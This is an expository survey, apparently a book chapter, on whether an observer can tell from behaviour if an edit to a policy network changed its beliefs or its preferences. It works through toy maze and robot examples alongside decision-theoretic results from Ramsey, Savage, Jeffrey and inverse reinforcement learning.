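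In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that starts out making mistakes and improves. They assume either that its regret becomes negligible on average, or that it converges to the best softmax policy. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring its reward, and prove that no guarantee is possible in other cases. Both assumptions still connect the agent's eventual behaviour to its reward. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on whether people's poor choices come from false beliefs or from an inability to optimise, which is the question an observer of an edited policy would most like to answer.

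### When the choice rule is slightly wrong

No real agent follows softmax exactly. Skalse and Abate examined the consequences of assuming the wrong model of an agent's behaviour in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and how sensitive the inferred reward is to such errors in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

Under the softmax formula, a small error can become a large one. The inferred advantage of one action over another is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which changes very quickly when one of them is rare. Suppose one mouse takes the wrong turn once in a thousand visits and another takes it once in a hundred thousand. With $\sigma=1$, the right turn has an advantage of 6.9 for the first mouse and 11.5 for the second. The mice behave differently on fewer than one visit in a thousand, yet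 their inferred preferences differ by 4.6. That is more than the difference in inferred preference between a woman who takes her umbrella on half of all mornings and one who takes it on 98 per cent.

Now suppose the mouse always knows which turn is better but takes the wrong one 5 per cent of the time, whatever is at stake. An observer who assumes softmax will infer an advantage of log(95/5) = 2.9 at every fork and conclude that the mouse values a crumb as much as a whole cheese. The inferred preferences are in the right order, but their strengths are meaningless. The observer needs accurate strengths to predict what the mouse would do for an uncertain prize, and therefore how a change in its beliefs would affect its behaviour.

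### Applying the assumptions to an edit

If a policy's beliefs were accurate, an edit that changes them makes them false. The assumption of rational expectations rules out false beliefs, so an observer who makes it after the edit will attribute the new behaviour to preferences. So will anyone who runs a standard program for inferring rewards on the edited policy. For example, if the edit makes a robot believe that a stuck door will open easily, they will conclude that the robot likes pushing the door.

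The tennis study's approach has the opposite bias. If the observer assumes that the mouse still wants cheese as much as before, they must attribute any change in its behaviour to its beliefs or its way of choosing. We have good independent reasons to think that Federer wants to win. But the maze network's trainers rewarded it for reaching cheese and it often went to the corner instead, so that reward is a poor guide to its preferences.

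An observer can be more even-handed by assuming only that the edit changed one parameter, without saying which. That one change then has to explain the new behaviour in every situation. Suppose the mouse can enter a side passage that may contain cheese of size $c$. Entering is worth

$$m\,p\,c+v$$

minus the effort of walking there, which stays the same. Here $p$ is the chance it gives to finding cheese, $m$ is its taste for cheese and $v$ is its liking for the passage. Before the edit $m=1$, $v=0$ and, when it can't see inside, $p=0.2$. After the edit, the value of a passage that may hold cheese of size 1 has risen from 0.2 to 0.6. Three changes would explain this.

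| Situation | Before the edit | $p$ rises to 0.6 when it can't see inside | $m$ rises to 3 | $v$ rises to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see inside, size 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Can't see inside, size 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Sees cheese of size 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Sees that it's empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Testing the policy with larger cheese distinguishes a liking for the passage from the other two explanations, and testing it with visible cheese distinguishes all three. If training included every row, the observer could identify the change without leaving the training distribution. If the policy's behaviour matched none of the columns, the edit must have changed something else, or more than one thing.

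Behaviour can distinguish a small change in a belief from a small change in a preference unless the two changes shift the advantage of an action by proportional amounts across the training situations. If the shifts are proportional, any small change in one parameter has the same effect as some change in the other, and more data from those situations won't help. When the mouse can't see inside, a slight change in $p$ shifts the value of entering in proportion to $c$, and a change in $v$ shifts it by the same amount everywhere. These shifts are proportional if all the cheese is the same size, which is also why the two edits at the fork were indistinguishable.

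The number of training situations therefore matters less than whether they vary in ways that help distinguish beliefs from preferences. The maze network trained on 100,000 mazes with different walls, but walls affect the route to a place in the same way whether the mouse believes the place contains cheese or wants to be there for its own sake. The cheese always earned the same reward, and reaching it ended the episode, so the mouse never had to decide what to do after arriving. Training that included cheeses of different values, or places that the mouse could see were empty, would have provided more evidence for the test.

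The test also requires the correct preferences from before the edit. A reward that fits the earlier behaviour isn't enough, because a shaping bonus that didn't affect behaviour under the old beliefs may affect it under the new ones. The observer could then wrongly reject a belief edit because they used the wrong reward to predict its effects.

It can also be unclear what counts as one parameter. When the experimenters fixed a single activation in channel 55, they changed one number in the network, but that number might affect the mouse's beliefs about many places, or both a belief and a preference. A belief that there is cheese at one square takes one parameter to describe, and so does a desire to be at that square. The assumption of a single change favours an explanation only if the observer has already decided which changes are simple, and there is little basis for deciding this in a network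 nobody designed by hand.

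## Whether choices among bets can fix an agent's beliefs

At the fork, a larger piece of cheese would have distinguished the belief edit from the preference edit. Bets let an observer vary the stakes on any event by promising the agent one prize if it happens and another if it doesn't. Since the 1920s, decision theorists have tried to show that a rational agent's choices among bets reveal its beliefs, even if those beliefs are false and the observer doesn't know at the start what the agent values.

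### Ramsey's coin and Savage's theorem

Frank Ramsey described a way to infer beliefs from choices among bets in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. Suppose a man would rather visit Paris than Leeds, and cares how a coin lands only because of what it wins him. An observer lets him choose between two bets, one that gives him Paris on heads and Leeds on tails, and one that does the reverse. If he is indifferent between them, he must think heads and tails equally likely, because otherwise he would prefer the bet that gives him Paris on the likelier side.

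The observer can now use the coin to measure how much he values other trips. If he is indifferent between a certain trip to York and a toss of the coin for Paris or Leeds, the utility of York is halfway between the other two. A toss for Paris or York then locates a trip three quarters of the way up, and further tosses fill in the scale. After that, one comparison gives his belief about any event $E$. If he is indifferent between prize $C$ for certain and a bet that gives him $A$ if $E$ happens and $B$ if it doesn't, then

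$$P(E)=\frac{U(C)-U(B)}{U(A)-U(B)}$$

Suppose an agent values a trip to Paris at 1 and a trip to Leeds at 0. If a trip he values at 0.7 is as good to him as a bet that gives him Paris if it rains tomorrow and Leeds if it doesn't, he thinks the chance of rain is 70 per cent.

Ramsey left many details unfinished, with the excuse that finishing them would be like calculating to seven decimal places a result valid only to two (quoted in Bradley 2004, *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*). Leonard Savage gave a full theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His agent chooses among *acts*, each of which assigns a prize to every possible state of the world. The acts include every such assignment, even ones that nobody could carry out, and the observer has to know which of any two acts the agent prefers.

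Savage's axioms require these preferences to be consistent. For example, someone who would rather win £10 on rain than on snow must also prefer to win £1,000 on rain than on snow. The agent's bets then rank events by how likely it thinks they are, and a lottery can turn this ranking into numbers. If the agent would rather bet on rain than on 699 of 1,000 equally likely tickets, but would rather bet on 701 tickets than on rain, its probability for rain is between 0.699 and 0.701. Savage assumes infinitely many states, so the comparisons can be as fine as the observer likes. *Context-dependent Utilities* concludes that the preferences determine exactly one probability for each event, and the utility of each prize up to a choice of zero and unit.

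Savage assigns utilities to prizes alone, so £100 has to be worth the same to the agent in every state. Without that condition, the agent's choices among bets no longer determine a unique set of probabilities.

### The same bets from different beliefs

Aumann raised this problem in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (published 1987), and Baccelli (2015) develops his example in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* In it, Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and she wants to know what he really thinks of her chances. A decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome.

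Suppose Mr Smith is indifferent between winning £10 if his wife lives and winning £10 if she dies. The decision theorist concludes that he gives her an even chance of survival. But he may think she has an 80 per cent chance of dying, and that money would mean only a quarter as much to him without her. To get the second explanation from the first, we multiply the probability of her death by 1.6 and the probability of her survival by 0.4, which turns 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.8 and 0.2. We then divide the utility of money in each state by that state's multiplier, so the utility of £1 changes from 1 in both states to 0.625 if she dies and 2.5 if she lives.

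| If she lives | If she dies | Even chance, money worth the same | 80% chance of death, money worth less then |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | nothing | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.2 × 25 = 5 |
| nothing | £10 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 |
| £4 | £4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| £9 | £2 | 4.5 + 1 = 5.5 | 4.5 + 1 = 5.5 |

Every bet has the same expected utility under both explanations, so even the choice frequencies of a softmax agent would be the same. In general, pick any positive weight $w_s$ for each state $s$, and let

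$$q_s=\frac{w_s\,p_s}{\sum_t w_t\,p_t},\qquad v_s(x)=\frac{u(x)}{w_s}$$

When $q_s$ multiplies $v_s$, the weights cancel except in the sum in the denominator. That sum is positive and the same for every act, so dividing by it doesn't change the order of the acts' expected utilities. In the example the weights average 1, so the sum is 1.

Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that this leaves little of Savage's conclusion. With suitable weights, any belief that gives every state some chance can fit any agent that satisfies the axioms. We could say that all such agents think every state equally likely, even though they bet differently. Bets can't even show that an agent thinks something impossible. In an example from Baccelli's earlier paper, an expert on a foreign election thinks one candidate will win, but dreads it so much that no payment would matter to her afterwards,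 so she bets as if he had no chance.

Bets do reveal something about preferences. Reweighting doesn't change how the agent ranks prizes or treats risk within each state, so Baccelli argues that choices identify desires much better than beliefs. Some forms of state-dependence also make an agent's bets inconsistent. Suppose Mr Smith gives his wife an even chance of surviving, but would become more cautious if she died, valuing each sum at its square root rather than its face value. He compares a bet on her death with a bet on an event he considers five times less likely, that she lives and a particular ball is drawn from a bag of five. For a prize of £100 he prefers the bet on the less likely event, since 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. For £9 he prefers the bet on her death, since 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.1 × 9. This switch violates the axiom about stakes, so the decision theorist would know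 that something was wrong, whereas the reweighted Mr Smith violates no axiom.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane pointed out in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that the probabilities inferred from an agent's bets can depend on the currency used. Suppose a trader thinks a dollar is equally likely to buy 100 or 150 yen next month, and values dollars equally in both cases. Her bets in dollars imply a probability of 0.5 for each exchange rate. But a yen is worth 1/100 of a dollar in one case and 1/150 in the other, so her bets in yen imply a probability of 0.6 for the 100-yen rate. An observer who saw only her bets in yen, and assumed she valued yen equally in both cases, would wrongly conclude that she thought the 100-yen rate more likely.

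Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, describes how this could mislead research on wishful thinking. People often seem to overestimate the chances of political outcomes they like, but part of the apparent bias may come from valuing money more when their side wins. He also quotes Savage's reply to Aumann, in which Savage called the problem serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

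Savage's theorem assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state, but an edit may change that. Suppose an agent gives two states equal probability and values prizes equally in both, and after an edit it bets as if the first state had a probability of 0.8. Either the edit raised this probability, or it made every prize worth 1.6 times as much in the first state and 0.4 times as much in the second. Larger prizes can't separate these explanations as they could at the fork, because here the new preference grows with the prize. Applying Savage's theorem would classify both as belief edits, while assuming rational expectations tends to lead to the opposite mistake of classifying a belief edit as a preference edit.

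### Ranking news instead of bets

Richard Jeffrey tried to do without the separation between states and prizes. In his theory, which he set out in *The Logic of Decision*, the agent ranks propositions by how welcome it would find the news that they are true. "It rains" and "I take the umbrella" both belong in the ranking, so acts are simply propositions that the agent can make true. The *desirability* $U$ of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If $X$ and $Y$ can't both be true, then

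$$U(X\text{ or }Y)=\frac{P(X)U(X)+P(Y)U(Y)}{P(X)+P(Y)}$$

Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, provided the mathematical foundations, including a theorem on how far the preferences determine the numbers. Even a complete ranking of propositions generally leaves room for a joint change in both:

$$P'(X)=P(X)\,[c\,U(X)+d],\qquad U'(X)=\frac{a\,U(X)+b}{c\,U(X)+d}$$

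The constants must satisfy $ad-bc>0$, which preserves the order of the desirabilities. The expression $cU+d$ must be positive for every proposition and equal 1 for a proposition certain to be true, so that the new probabilities are positive and sum to 1. The averaging rule still holds because $P'$ and $P'U'$ are both sums of fixed multiples of $P$ and $PU$, and $P$ and $PU$ each add up across incompatible propositions.

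Suppose a woman planning a picnic thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of a storm, a 50 per cent chance of cloud and a 25 per cent chance of sunshine, and she assigns them desirabilities of −1, 0 and 1. Take $a=1$, $b=0$, $c=0.6$ and $d=1$.

| News | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.25 | −1 | 0.10 | −2.50 |
| Storm or cloud | 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.60 | −0.42 |
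| Cloud | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Storm or sunshine | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cloud or sunshine | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Sunshine | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.625 |

An agent's ranking of bets can fit more than one combination of beliefs and preferences. She may think storms and sunshine equally likely, and dislike storms as much as she likes sunshine. Or she may think sunshine four times as likely as a storm, and dislike storms four times as much as she likes sunshine. Her ranking would be the same in both cases.

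This freedom is narrower than the one in Savage's theory, where each state could have its own weight. Here the weight depends only on desirability, so equally desirable propositions keep the same relative probabilities. In the picnic example, $c$ must lie between −1 and 1, because otherwise the probability of a storm or of sunshine would be zero or negative. If some news were 100 times as good as sunshine and other news 100 times as bad as a storm, $c$ would have to lie between −0.01 and 0.01.

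If desirability has no upper or lower limit, $c$ must be zero, since any other value would make some probability negative. The probabilities are then unique. A limit on only one side still leaves some freedom, and nothing suggests that desirability is unbounded for a mouse whose best prospect is one piece of cheese. A discussion in the forum post *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* mentions another way to restore uniqueness, by letting the agent compare probabilities directly. If the woman could tell us that she considers storms and sunshine equally likely, $c$ would again have to be zero. But we would then be relying on a report of her beliefs as well as her preferences.

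### Letting the agent influence the outcome

Jacques Drèze proposed in 1961 that observers should watch agents who can affect which state comes about. Someone who only bets on a race can't show how much more she would value money if one side won, but a runner can show it by how hard she trains.

Suppose training improves a runner's chance of winning. Paying her £100 if she wins makes her train harder, and paying her if she loses makes her train less. If it takes £400 for losing to cancel the effect of £100 for winning, money is worth four times as much to her when she wins as when she loses. The observer can then correct for this difference when inferring her beliefs from her bets. If she is indifferent between £100 on winning and £100 on losing at her current level of training, she must think losing is four times as likely as winning, so she gives herself a 20 per cent chance of winning.

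This requires the observer to know what her efforts cost her. Baccelli shows that hidden costs can exactly cancel the effects of an agent's influence, so that her choices still satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Suppose a bet pays £49, £25 or £1, and an agent considers it worth £25. She may value money at face value and give the three payments chances of 20, 60 and 20 per cent. Or she may expect her efforts to change those chances to about 34, 49 and 17 per cent, at a cost that leaves her valuing each payment at its square root. The expected square root is 5, so the bet is again worth £25 to her. An observer who can't tell whether she is making an effort therefore still can't tell which chances she assigns.

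Influence also doesn't help if the agent would make the same effort whatever the stakes. If Mr Smith were operating on his wife himself, he would presumably do everything he could to save her regardless of his bets. Tsakas points out that an agent also can't influence something that has already happened. The mouse can't influence where the cheese is. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, disputes that influence is the only solution, though the other solutions make different demands on the agent.

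### Asking the agent to suppose or report a probability

In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983) proposed asking agents what they would prefer under a hypothetical probability distribution, and required their actual preferences to be consistent with the answers.

We can ask Mr Smith to suppose that a fair coin will decide whether his wife lives. If he would then be indifferent between an extra £100 if she lives and an extra £400 if she dies, money must be worth four times as much to him if she lives, since the two outcomes are equally likely. In his real bets he was indifferent between equal sums, so he must think her death four times as likely as her survival.

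*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) explains that the 1983 method doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because it starts from a hypothetical distribution that the observer chooses arbitrarily. Another system, by Karni and David Schmeidler, does guarantee one. In the 2016 version, published in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences*, the agent has one set of preferences over ordinary acts and another over lotteries whose outcomes combine a state and a prize, such as "she lives and you get £100". The two sets must agree within each state. Tsakas notes that Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane also let the agent compare lotteries in different states.

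The weakness is that nobody can give Mr Smith these choices. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond choices in this way. The agent also has to set its real beliefs aside. If Mr Smith can't stop thinking that his wife will probably die, he may treat the question about the coin as a real bet and say that £100 is worth the same to him whether she lives or dies. The observer would then wrongly conclude that he values money equally in both states and gives her an even chance of surviving.

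Charles Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* for the simpler approach of asking people for their probabilities. Tsakas gives the example of a study by Adeline Delavande, who combined women's stated chances of becoming pregnant with their choices of contraceptive to estimate how much they valued different outcomes. Because the women had stated their beliefs, Delavande only had to infer their preferences from their choices.

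Economists have often distrusted such answers because people may not act on what they say. Paying for accuracy doesn't necessarily solve this. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment scheme under which someone who values money equally in every state, and doesn't mind risk, earns the most on average by reporting their true probability. But Mr Smith, who thinks his wife has an 80 per cent chance of dying, would do best to report an even chance. Money is worth a quarter as much to him if she dies, so the two outcomes carry equal weight in his choice (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 × 1). Paying him for accuracy brings back the problem that the question was meant to avoid, because the payment is itself a bet on the state.

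Tsakas therefore suggests asking about a different event. In his example, a paralysed man may or may not recover. He has unknowingly joined a trial, and his wife knows that he has an even chance of receiving a promising drug or a placebo. She cares very much whether he recovers, but once that is settled, she doesn't care which he took. The observer offers her bets on whether he took the drug. Some count only if he recovers, and the others only if he doesn't. Within each set, money is worth the same to her whichever he took.

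Suppose these bets show that she would put the chance that he took the drug at 3/4 if he recovers and at 1/3 if he doesn't. If $r$ is her overall probability that he recovers, her beliefs must add up to the even chance that she knows about:

$$\tfrac34 r+\tfrac13(1-r)=\tfrac12$$

So $r=0.4$. The chance that he both recovers and took the placebo is 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1. Dividing this by the one-half chance of the placebo gives 0.2, the probability of recovery she would have had without the trial. The method fails if she thinks the drug is useless, because she would put the chance that he took it at one half whether or not he recovered, and any $r$ would fit. It also works only if she accepts the stated odds and has no separate feelings about the drug, although this is easier to believe than that she doesn't care whether her husband recovers.

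Tsakas assumes that the agent has an actual belief the method can reveal, whereas much of the theoretical work on Savage's problem treats a belief only as a number in a model of the agent's choices.

### What a policy's actions leave out

The maze mouse makes almost none of the choices these theorems require. Even with only 10 states and 4 prizes, Savage's observer would need to know how the agent ranks 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, acts. At a fork, the mouse can take either path, stay put or turn back. It can't choose an act that gives it cheese on a path where there isn't any, or one that makes a corner worth three times as much if the cheese is on the left. Watching it at many forks shows the observer more choices, but only among acts the mazes contain, and these may be much the same at every fork.

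The main obstacle is that the maze network trained only on pictures of mazes, so a display of odds and prizes would be far outside its training distribution. It might still move left or right, but we would have no reason to treat this as accepting or refusing a bet. Its lack of memory matters less, since a reactive policy could respond to a bet if the current picture showed the stakes. The network also can't suppose that a coin decides where the cheese is, and it can't report how likely something is, since it outputs only probabilities of moves. A language model can at least answer questions about probabilities, though its answers may not match the beliefs that guide its actions.

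Engineers could obtain many of the missing choices by training the network to take bets, with larger rewards for better ones. However, the training would change the network, which might learn to respond to the displayed odds using computations that have little to do with how it finds cheese. An edit that moved the mouse's apparent target in a maze might then leave its bets unchanged. The observer could conclude either that the edit had changed only the mouse's preferences, or that the mouse used one estimate of the cheese's location for betting and another for walking.

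## What behaviour in changed environments can reveal

An experimenter can change the maze mouse's maze, even though they can't offer the mouse a bet. In a new maze, the explanation that an edit changed the mouse's beliefs may predict different actions from the explanation that it changed its preferences. How much a test outside the training distribution reveals depends on what the observer can assume about how the agent responds to the change.

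### A larger piece of cheese

At the fork with cheese worth 1, the mouse went left 57 per cent of the time after either of two edits. One edit raised $p$, its probability that the cheese was on the left, from 0.1 to 0.9, and the other raised $v$, its taste for the left path, from 0 to 1.6. If the experimenter uses cheese worth 2 instead, the advantage of left is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.1 for the belief-edited mouse and 0.1 × 2 + 1.6 − 0.9 × 2 − 0.5 = −0.5 for the preference-edited mouse.

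| | Cheese worth 1 | Cheese worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | goes left 21% of the time | 11% |
| After raising $p$ to 0.9 | 57% | 75% |
| After raising $v$ to 1.6 | 57% | 38% |

A larger piece of cheese draws each mouse more strongly towards the side where it expects the cheese to be, and the two mice expect it on opposite sides. In 20 visits, the belief-edited mouse would go left about 15 times and the preference-edited mouse about 8. An experimenter studying a network that outputs its probabilities can read them directly instead of counting turns.

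These predictions assume that the policy responds to the size of the cheese. A policy that ignores size goes left 57 per cent of the time after either edit, so the test cannot distinguish the two edits. This could easily happen if every piece of cheese in training was the same size, because training would not have rewarded the network for telling sizes apart.

The predictions also depend on the test changing nothing else. Suppose the unfamiliar piece leaves the preference-edited mouse unsure where the cheese is, and its $p$ rises to 0.5. Its advantage for left becomes 1 + 1.6 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.1, and it goes left 75 per cent of the time, like the belief-edited mouse.

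Finally, the test depends on the mouse valuing cheese in proportion to its amount. If the mouse is nearly full after one helping, so that the double piece is worth only 1.2, the test barely separates the two edits. The belief-edited mouse goes left 61 per cent of the time and the preference-edited mouse 53 per cent.

The experimenter can check some of this by running the same test on the unedited policy. If doubling the size of the cheese lowers that policy's figure from 21 to 11 per cent, the policy detects size and values it in the expected way. If the figure stays at 21 per cent, the experimenter needs a different test. The check isn't conclusive, because the edit may also have changed how the network responds to size.

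The test can't distinguish the belief-edited mouse from one that has come to dislike cheese. To tell them apart, the experimenter could put the cheese in plain view and see whether the mouse avoids it.

### Finding the reward when the beliefs are known

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers an experimenter who can change the agent's environment at will. It assumes that the agent's reward depends only on the state it is in, and that the agent knows how each new environment works and takes the best action there.

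The experimenter first finds the agent's favourite and least favourite states by making it choose between staying in one state and moving to another. For every remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the favourite and least favourite states, and adjusts the odds to find where the agent switches. A single environment can offer this choice in every state, so about 21 environments are enough to measure 100 states, each to within a hundredth of the range from least favourite to favourite.

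This is close to Ramsey's method, with the environment's dynamics in place of his coin. It works only if the agent knows the odds. Suppose an edit makes an agent think that every gamble succeeds half as often as it really does. The agent will then value a state 40 per cent of the way from worst to best the same as a gamble that really has an 80 per cent chance of success. An experimenter who assumed that the agent knew the odds would place the state 80 per cent of the way up and wrongly conclude that the edit had changed the agent's preferences.

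In a more realistic setting, an experimenter may be able to move only the walls. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent always takes the shortest route to a square $x$. It may also like a square $y$ on the way, but its behaviour in this maze doesn't show whether it does. When the experimenter rearranges the walls so that $x$ is 11 steps away and $y$ only 4, the agent goes to $y$ and stays there. With a discount factor of 0.8, this would mean that $y$ is worth at least 0.8⁷ (about 21 per cent) of what $x$ is worth to the agent.

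They also simulated agents on grids of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that used observations from only one maze had an average worst error of more than 5. They report that it was effective to choose a series of mazes that would rule out as many candidate rewards as possible. However, no series of mazes can rule out the possibility that an agent is indifferent to everything.

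If the agent follows a softmax policy, observing it in two environments can be enough to identify its reward. Cao and colleagues assume that the agent has the same reward in both environments and that the observer knows its beliefs and discount factor in each. In the earlier problem with 10 states and 4 actions, requiring the reward to be the same in both environments gives 40 equations for 20 unknown state values. If the environments differ enough, only a constant added to every reward remains unknown. Changing the agent's discount factor instead of the transitions can also work. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

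*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition that an observer can check to tell whether environments "differ enough". In the same example, the observer arranges the transition probabilities and discount factors in a matrix with 40 rows and 20 columns. The reward is identifiable exactly when the matrix has *rank* 19, meaning that 19 of its columns are linearly independent. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains failures in terms of shaping bonuses. Two environments can't reveal a change to the reward if each has a shaping bonus that produces that change without altering the policy there.

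Rolland and colleagues prove that observing an agent in more environments, however many, can't fully identify its reward if the problem has an *exogenous* variable, one that changes independently of the agent's actions and everything else in the environment, as the weather does. A commuter who loves sunshine may make the same choices as one who is indifferent to it, since neither can make the sun shine. But the observer may not need to tell the two apart, because Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which any reward that fits the behaviour in the known environments yields the best policy in a new one.

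All these results assume that the agent has true beliefs about each environment, but a belief edit may have made those beliefs false. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough, a reward that fits both policies is either unique up to a constant or doesn't exist. If the observer finds that no reward fits, at least one of the assumptions must be wrong, possibly the assumption of true beliefs.

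After the edit, the robot at the stuck door pushes instead of walking away, either because it now gives a push a 0.9 chance of success, up from 0.1, or because it now gets a reward of 0.79 for every push. If someone bricks up the doorway in plain view, the belief-edited robot walks away, but the preference-edited robot pushes the bricks forever, because pushing is worth 0.79/(1 − 0.9) = 7.9 to it and walking away is worth only 6.

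If the real robot walks away from the bricks, the observer can rule out a reward of 0.79 per push, but not a smaller one. Any reward between 0.24 and 0.6 would make a robot with the old beliefs push the stuck door and leave the bricks alone. To test for these smaller rewards, the observer can return to the stuck door and make walking away worth 8. The belief-edited robot still pushes, because it expects 8.90 from staying at the door. A robot with the old beliefs would push only for a reward of at least 0.62, which would also have made it push the bricks, so no fixed reward for pushing explains all these choices.

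This argument depends on the robot recognising the bricks. If the belief edit made the robot expect every doorway to open, it would push the bricks too, and the observer could easily mistake that belief for a preference for pushing.

### Finding the beliefs when the reward is known

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, assume that an observer knows an agent's utility and tests the agent under many *interventions*, which are deliberate changes to variables in its environment. They also assume that the agent knows which intervention is in force and does nearly as well as possible under all of them. Its choices then determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility, including which variables influence which others and with what probabilities. The model is exact if the agent performs optimally, and when the agent falls slightly short,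 the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

A best-action mouse at the fork shows the idea of the proof. With cheese worth 1 and a corner worth 0.5, left is better only if the chance that the cheese is there exceeds 0.75. The experimenter tells the mouse that with probability $\alpha$ they will move the cheese to the left, and that otherwise they will leave it where it is. The mouse switches to the left when

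$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)p=0.75$$

If the mouse switches at $\alpha=0.72$, its original $p$ was 0.1, and if it switches at $\alpha=0.5$, its original $p$ was 0.5. A mouse with a $p$ of 0.9 goes left from the start, so the experimenter has to suggest moving the cheese to the right instead, and the mouse switches when the chance of that move reaches one in six.

The theorem has exceptions, but only in very particular environments. For instance, a variable that changes how much a prize varies but not its average value won't affect the choices of an agent that maximises the average. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't change the environment variables that affect the agent's utility. It can therefore apply to a medical diagnosis or a single turn at the fork, but not to a walk through a maze.

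The theorem often doesn't apply after a belief edit, because an agent with false beliefs will probably do badly under some of the interventions. The switching point would still reveal a false belief if the mouse acted sensibly on it and the observer knew the mouse's utility. Suppose an edit adds 1.2 to the mouse's utility for taking the left path and leaves its $p$ at 0.1. The mouse now switches at $\alpha=0.06$, and an observer who used its old utility would infer a $p$ of 0.74 and mistake the preference edit for a belief edit.

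Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. Their agent accepts instructions, like a maintenance robot that may either repair a machine or find an engineer. Its choice between two such options carries information about which is more likely to succeed. They show that the policy of an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals determines the environment's transition probabilities, within an error of

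$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $P$ is the true probability of a transition, $n$ is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and $\delta$ limits how far its success rate falls short of the best possible. If $P$ is one half, an agent that handles 51 sub-goals in sequence as well as possible reveals $P$ to within 0.1. In the paper's experiments, the error fell as agents learned to handle longer sequences, and the method recovered accurate models even from agents that strongly violated the competence assumption.

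Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities if it is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first action. The maze network presents a more basic problem, because its only input is a picture and nobody can give it a different goal.

An edit may change what an agent believes about only one transition, such as what happens when it pushes a door. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) constructs goals that isolate a single transition and bounds the error in the agent's model of it, without requiring the agent to be good at everything. The method is of limited use for checking an edit because the bound depends on the agent performing well on those goals, and a false belief about the transition would often make it perform badly.

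### Leaving both unknown

The theorems differ in what they infer and in what the observer has to know already.

| Work | What changes | What the observer knows or assumes | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and Singh | transitions | true beliefs, best action | reward, up to scale and a constant |
| Cao and colleagues | transitions or discount factor | beliefs, discount factors, softmax | reward, up to a constant |
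| Rolland and colleagues | transitions or discount factor | beliefs, discount factors, softmax | reward, up to a constant |
| Richens and Everitt | environment variables | utility, nearly optimal choices | causal model |
| Richens and colleagues | goals | goals, a minimum success rate | transition probabilities |

None of them leaves both beliefs and preferences unknown. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that we cannot recover both from behaviour without further assumptions.

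But an observer can combine the two approaches if the agent believes what the observer tells it. Suppose the observer sets the chance that the cheese is on the left and tells the mouse that chance. This temporarily replaces the mouse's own belief, so its choices reveal its preferences. The observer can then use those preferences to work out what the mouse believes when nobody tells it the chance.

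| What the mouse learns | After raising $p$ to 0.9 | After raising $v$ to 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese is certainly on the right | goes left 18% of the time | 52% |
| Even chance | 38% | 75% |
| Cheese is certainly on the left | 62% | 89% |
| Nothing | 57% | 57% |

For the belief-edited mouse, the first three rows show that the advantage of left is twice the chance that the cheese is on the left, minus 1.5. Without an announcement, the advantage is 0.3, so the mouse must put the chance at 0.9. For the preference-edited mouse, the advantage is twice the chance plus 0.1, so the same advantage of 0.3 means it puts the chance at 0.1. The announcement serves the same purpose as asking Mr Smith to suppose that a coin will decide whether his wife lives, except that here the experimenter can actually place the cheese by tossing a coin.

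So a changed environment can restore identifiability, at least in this small example, if announcements fix the agent's beliefs while its preferences and way of choosing stay the same.

An edit may also affect how the mouse responds to the announcements. If the mouse goes left 57 per cent of the time whatever it hears, its belief about the cheese's location may have become too firm for the announcements to change, or its preferences may have changed so that it no longer cares about cheese.

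### When two world models fit all the data

Each reading gave an exact prediction for the larger cheese at the fork because we had written out everything the mouse believed. An observer of a real agent usually knows less. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much such an observer can predict about what the agent will do in a new environment from its past behaviour.

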